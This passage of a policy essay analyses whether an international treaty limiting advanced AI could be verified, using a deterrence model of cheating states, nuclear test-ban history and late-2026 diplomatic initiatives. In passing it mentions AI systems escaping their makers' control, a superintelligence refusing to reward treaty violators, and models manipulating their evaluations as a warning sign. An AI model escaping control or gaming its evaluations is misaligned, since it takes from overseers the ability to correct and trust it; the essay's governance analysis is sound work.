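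A government that expects the winner of an AI race to gain a decisive lead will put G very high. An essay in Lawfare, which considers the race misguided, describes participants who believe the winner will "rule the world." It warns that coming second could mean annihilation if a war followed. If such beliefs raised G from 9 to 99, monitors would have to catch more than 99 percent of attempts.

A government's fear of losing control of the system lowers G, its expected gain from cheating. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the system escapes its maker's control, and that this would be a loss of 20 for the maker. The expected gain falls to 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, and the detection rate needed to deter cheating falls to 76 percent. If the chance of losing control is above 31 percent, the expected gain is negative, and a rational government would not cheat even if nobody was monitoring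 it. Some officials take this danger seriously. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a November letter in which the UK's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that no known method ensures that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

But fear restrains a state only if holding back makes it safer. A state that expects a rival to build the same system faces the danger either way and may prefer to be first. Progress in safety research could also make cheating more attractive to a government that thinks its engineers have solved the control problem.

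In the model, d counts only violations detected before the system is finished. If monitors eventually discover 95 percent of violations, but only 60 percent of those in time, d is 57 percent. Daley writes that discovering a prohibited run after someone has trained and copied the AI model gives the other side information but no warning. P may also fall, since a state that already has the system is harder to punish. He therefore wants monitoring to continue during training, with a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

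Governments could also try to raise the penalty, P. With a gain of 9, a penalty of 9 would cut the required detection rate to 50 percent. But it is hard to find a penalty of that size that other states would impose. Daley suggests graduated consequences such as closer inspections or the loss of reciprocal market access, which are believable but small compared with a decisive lead. War would be a large enough penalty, but a nuclear-armed state that cheated might doubt that anyone would start one.

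Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that a future AI system could itself punish those who break a treaty controlling advanced AI. If governments and companies widely agreed that nobody should profit from breaking the treaty, a well-behaved superintelligence might learn of that agreement and refuse to reward the violators who built it. Manheim expects only a marginal effect. A violator could try to train the system to be loyal only to its builder. Manheim thinks this would be self-defeating because nobody could trust such a system, but a government confident in its engineers might disagree.

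### Leaders, rivals and middle powers

The table applies the model to four kinds of state. The numbers are invented, but the reasons beside them show why the same monitoring might deter one state and not another.

| State | Gain from undetected cheating | Loss if others catch it in time | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 4: it is already ahead | 1: it would probably win a renewed race | 80% |
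| Close rival | 9: it could move from second to first | 3: it would probably lose a renewed race | 75% |
| Middle power | 1: it has too few chips to get far | 3: it would lose trade and access to chips | 25% |
| Non-party | 3: it has few chips, but members are holding back | 1: it already lives with sanctions | 75%, mostly without inspectors |

The state leading in AI gains less from cheating than its closest rival does, but it would also lose less if the agreement collapsed. Its decision whether to join matters more than its decision whether to cheat. Daley notes that a leader expecting a durable and decisive advantage has no incentive to accept even an agreement that monitors AI development without limiting it, because monitoring could warn rivals and give them time to respond.

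The leading country could also slow down alone. mtslive's *America First* asks whether the United States, which it calls the only country able to produce a frontier model, could do this. It points out that the case for global coordination depends on the belief that China would otherwise overtake. MIRI replies that the country in second place would catch up and continue development. Both may be right over different periods. A country six months ahead can pause for up to about six months without being overtaken, but MIRI thinks making superintelligence safe may take years.

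A close rival to the leader has strong reasons both to sign an agreement and to cheat on it. It would probably lose an open race, so it gains from an agreement that stops the leader from advancing. But it also has the most to gain from advancing in secret, and it will suspect the leader of doing so. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that if Beijing restrained its developers while believing that American laboratories were secretly advancing, it would have every reason to defect.

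Most middle powers have little prospect of building a prohibited system, so it matters more whether they will help enforce the rules on others. This is especially true of countries like the Netherlands and South Korea, which make equipment or memory that AI chips require and would lose sales. Smaller countries would also have to help pay for monitoring, and MIRI expects them to hesitate because the cost would be large relative to their economies.

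States that buy AI also want some control over it. At a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, according to allAfrica (2026). A treaty run by the United States and China would offer such a government protection from an AI race it cannot win, but little say in the rules.

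### The states that stay outside

When some states hold back under a treaty, the others have more to gain by staying out. Suppose three equally matched states are racing for a prize worth 9. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning, so the race is worth 3 to each. If two sign a treaty and stop, the third can expect almost the whole prize. The effect is weaker if the third state was racing mainly because it feared the other two, since their restraint also removes much of its reason to hurry.

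MIRI describes several ways countries outside an agreement could weaken it before any of them came close to superintelligence. Members would have to pay to spy on these countries. Researchers might move to them, and a member government could secretly send prohibited work there. Companies outside the agreement would avoid the costs of complying and could undercut companies inside it, which would then lobby their governments to leave or never join. Outside countries could also keep improving chips and algorithms, which would reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs, though MIRI thinks a country with little computing power would need many years to cancel the members' advantage this way.

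MIRI would deal with outsiders mainly by denying them AI chips and the machines that make them. It considers state-of-the-art AI hardware virtually impossible for anyone else to make if the United States, China and their close allies all joined. The chips outsiders already had would gradually wear out.

A coalition could control 99 percent of the world's AI chips and still face a dangerous outsider. One percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is 200,000, enough to perform about 2.5×10^27 FLOP in a year at 40 percent of peak speed, or five training runs the size of Grok 4's. This is why MIRI considers it vital that every country with very many chips joins. Denying chips to outsiders also encourages smuggling and gives them a reason to build their own chip industry, as American export controls have done in China.

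MIRI would also encourage states to join by letting members use the coalition's supervised data centers for beneficial work and having richer members give poorer ones money and technical advice. The United States and China would pay for much of the early monitoring. These offers should appeal to states that want medical research or better public services, but much less to a state that expects to take all the gains from advanced AI by staying out. Any state could delay joining to get better terms. Supervised access also spreads skills useful in a later breakout.

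The third reply is pressure. MIRI's draft treaty already provides for sanctions, sabotage and force, and MIRI would add visa bans, restrictions on raw materials, and bans on importing AI services from countries outside the treaty. Researchers who moved to one of those countries to do banned work would risk arrest. The threat of arrest might slow the loss of talent, but democracies could find it hard to treat scientists who emigrate as suspects.

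MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as precedents, but sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program, and the campaign against Iran's program has involved open war as well as sanctions. A coalition that threatened a country outside its AI agreement would risk attacking a harmless project because of bad intelligence, or convincing a government that it needed powerful AI to defend itself.

Financial regulation offers a milder model. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body whose risk group Wagman used to chair, sets rules against money laundering. It has no treaty and no power to punish governments, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as risky. This has pushed many governments to change their laws. North Korea, however, has spent more than a decade on the blacklist, so the method works best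 on states that want to trade.

### Who decides what counts as adequate

Better monitoring reduces uncertainty about cheating, but states still have to decide whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites, where they might also spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and Daley observes that neither came from a technical expert.

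A made-up example shows how both numbers could be reasonable. Suppose that instruments recorded 20 suspicious tremors a year and that five of them were secret tests. Inspectors who visited three sites at random would have a 60 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven visits would raise the chance to 92 percent. If a cheat stood to gain 9 by escaping detection and lose 1 if caught, seven visits would be just enough to deter it, and three would be far too few. If the gain and loss were equal, three would be enough. Two governments that agreed on the seismic evidence could therefore still disagree about how many inspections the treaty needed, if they judged a cheat's gains and losses differently.

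The two sides also differed over inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and the talks on a complete ban failed. Later that year they signed a treaty that still allowed underground tests, the only kind whose ban would have required intrusive inspections.

Much of the argument over verification concerned cavity decoupling, in which a state sets off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. In 1966, American scientists showed that the technique worked in a Mississippi salt dome, where it reduced the seismic signal about seventyfold, though the explosion was equivalent to less than 400 tons of TNT. It was much less clear whether a cheating state could dig a cavity for a useful weapon test, keep the radioactive gases inside and hide the construction.

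Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to explain how politicians used that uncertainty. Opponents of a complete ban chose the assumptions most favorable to a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard evasion would be and how much a cheater would suffer if the attempt failed. Both sides made technical claims, but the science alone did not favor either side's standard.

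An AI treaty would invite the same argument. A critic could rightly cite Rahman's estimate that a developer could split a run of 10^26 FLOP among sites too small to register, and a supporter could rightly answer that doing so would take 4,706 secret sites and $3.8 billion. The critic would have a much better case if the cap were 10^24 FLOP, because two small sites would be enough. Daley expects some objections to expose real defects and others to be attempts to kill the agreement, presented as engineering requirements.

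Domestic rules can let a skeptical minority keep a state out of an agreement. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of senators voting, so 34 senators can block one if they consider its monitoring inadequate. A president might avoid the Senate by making a less formal agreement, but a successor could abandon it more easily.

Agreeing on the standard first could make it harder to keep raising it. Negotiators might require, for example, a 90 percent chance of detecting an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP within 30 days. Daley wants any later demand for more access to rest on tested evidence, with independent replication and published uncertainty ranges. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The group shows that technical work can come before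 political agreement, but AI is changing much too fast to wait two decades.

### What divides supporters and opponents of an agreement

The MIRI researchers who drafted the treaty think that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, and that the main thing missing is political will. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* expresses similar confidence in inspections, proposing that inspectors work alongside laboratory and data-center staff, question them and check the hardware by hand. Secretly starting a large training run would then be like trying to take off without the control tower noticing. The comparison is fair for a declared data center whose government cooperates, but not for a site the inspectors don't know about.

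Daley thinks his more modest proposal, to monitor large training runs without capping them, is plausible if both countries expect development to continue and neither expects a small lead to become a monopoly. Catching every violation would then matter less. But the warning that monitoring provides would not by itself prevent the system that MIRI fears, and each government might respond to a warning by speeding up.

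Wagman argues that the United States and China could make an agreement without trusting each other or agreeing on what AI is for, because neither gains from losing control of it. They would choose warning signs in advance and slow specified kinds of development when those signs appeared. Her examples of warning signs include AI systems doing a growing share of AI research, models trying harder to manipulate their evaluations, and unusual increases in computing power. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the rational choice.

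In the model's terms, she wants to raise d and P. But a rival could observe some of her warning signs much more easily than others. An increase in computing power may be visible from outside, but usually only the laboratory would know that a model had tried to manipulate its tests. A government would have to report this against its own interest. Wagman recognizes that evaluators working inside companies do not solve the problem between rival states.

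Others conclude from the same risk of cheating that restraint would be imprudent, and that the safest course is to stay ahead of any rival that might advance in secret. A paper from the Hoover Institution (2024) urged the United States to work hard with its allies to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI, arguing that Chinese models were already impressive and that China could partly make up for its shortage of computing power. Skeptics of restraint can add that great powers have rarely, if ever, given up a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute.

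| Judgment | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Political will is the main obstacle (MIRI) | monitors can find enough of the world's chips, and research restrictions keep small projects harmless |
| Aim for warning first (Daley) | large runs remain necessary for important advances, and neither side expects a decisive lead |
| A pact can work without trust (Wagman) | both governments fear losing control, and rivals can observe the warning signs |
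| Restraint is imprudent | a secret cheat could gain a decisive lead, and the leader can keep its own AI under control |

These judgments differ on facts as well as values. One dispute is whether a lead of a few months could become permanent. Another is whether the first country to build superintelligence could control it. MIRI is confident that nobody could with present methods, so it sees nothing to gain from winning the race, whereas the case for racing depends on there being something to gain. The two sides also disagree about how small a dangerous project could be, which largely determines whether monitors could find it.

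Better tests could show states whether developers can control their models, and trial inspections could show them what monitors miss. It is harder to find out whether a country could gain a decisive lead in AI, because the only conclusive test would be for one to do so.

### Comparing an agreement with a race

The realistic alternative to an imperfect agreement is unregulated competition, because no government can choose an agreement that everybody obeys. Suppose that any project to build superintelligence, whether open or secret, has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe for everyone, and that otherwise its builder dominates the others. Suppose also that under an agreement there is a 25 percent chance that the rival cheats and completes its project. The table shows the risks for a state that would comply with the agreement.

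| Situation | Chance of catastrophe | Chance that the rival dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Race with an even chance of winning | 20% | 40% |
| Race with a 90 percent chance of winning | 20% | 8% |
| Agreement with a 25 percent chance of successful cheating | 5% | 20% |
| Agreement that everyone obeys | 0% | 0% |

A state with an even chance of winning should clearly prefer the leaky agreement if it mainly wants to avoid domination and catastrophe. The agreement would halve the risk of domination and cut the risk of catastrophe by three-quarters. Even if hurried work without outside checks made a secret project twice as likely as an open one to end in catastrophe, the overall risk of catastrophe would be only 10 percent.

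A state confident in its lead faces a harder choice. Signing the agreement would cut its risk of catastrophe by 15 percentage points but add 12 points to its risk of being dominated, and the state would give up a 72 percent chance of dominating everyone else. It would probably sign only if it considered catastrophe at least about as bad as being dominated and had little desire to dominate others. The agreement would become more attractive as the state's lead shrank.

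These figures leave out the cost of monitoring and the benefits that a pause would delay, such as new medicines. They also leave out the danger that members would start a war while enforcing the rules. But a critic who rejects an agreement because a quarter of cheats might succeed should explain why a race would be safer.

### What governments proposed in late 2026

AI quickly became a routine subject of diplomacy. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about it at the UN General Assembly in 2026, up from three in 2017. But governments have mostly discussed how to check AI companies, and much less how to check one another.

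| Initiative | Checks on developers | Checks on states |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | outside testing "where appropriate" | none |
| Manchester Compact (planned) | independent experts would check how developers manage risks | none announced |
| UN framework (proposed) | independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models | none specified |
| US-China talks | no details published | none published |

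French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call on November 9. The declaration, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), recognizes that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised mechanisms for shutting down their systems. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China was among the first signers.

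Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call, allAfrica reports. He also argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in signatories' markets. That would give the call some of the force that CeSIA found missing, at least over companies that want European customers, but it would not restrain a secret government project.

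Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" when it leads the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should report risks and incidents; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The UK's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards for discussion and has offered its expertise to other countries. The institute could help governments trust a safety test, but none of the four guardrails would let one government inspect another's data centers.

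In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had presented Britain as an honest broker. A middle power may be well suited to that role because it is not about to win the AI race, but it cannot make the leading countries accept inspections. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain needs both the United States and China on board.

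At the Barbados summit on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and help for countries that lack expertise. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods "to evaluate and verify risks," according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). No other public proposal comes as close to the language of arms control. But verifying that a model is safe is a different task from verifying that a state has not trained a forbidden one, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

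The American government has been more cautious about binding rules. President Trump played down the risks of AI in September, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that he also brought together technology executives that month, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation.

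His government has nevertheless begun to discuss AI with China. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails," but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements.

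Before the September meeting, the Center for American Progress had argued that AI control needed time more than chips, energy or money, and that the two countries could create that time together. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks both countries would benefit from sharing safety tests. It notes that China has four years of experience registering and testing AI models under rules that did not dramatically slow innovation. Shared tests would be easier to agree on than a cap, because neither country would have to stop anything or open its data centers.

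The think tank IFP recommends that the United States also use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. The two governments could start this work before deciding on any limit, and trial inspections would give them better estimates of d than they have now.
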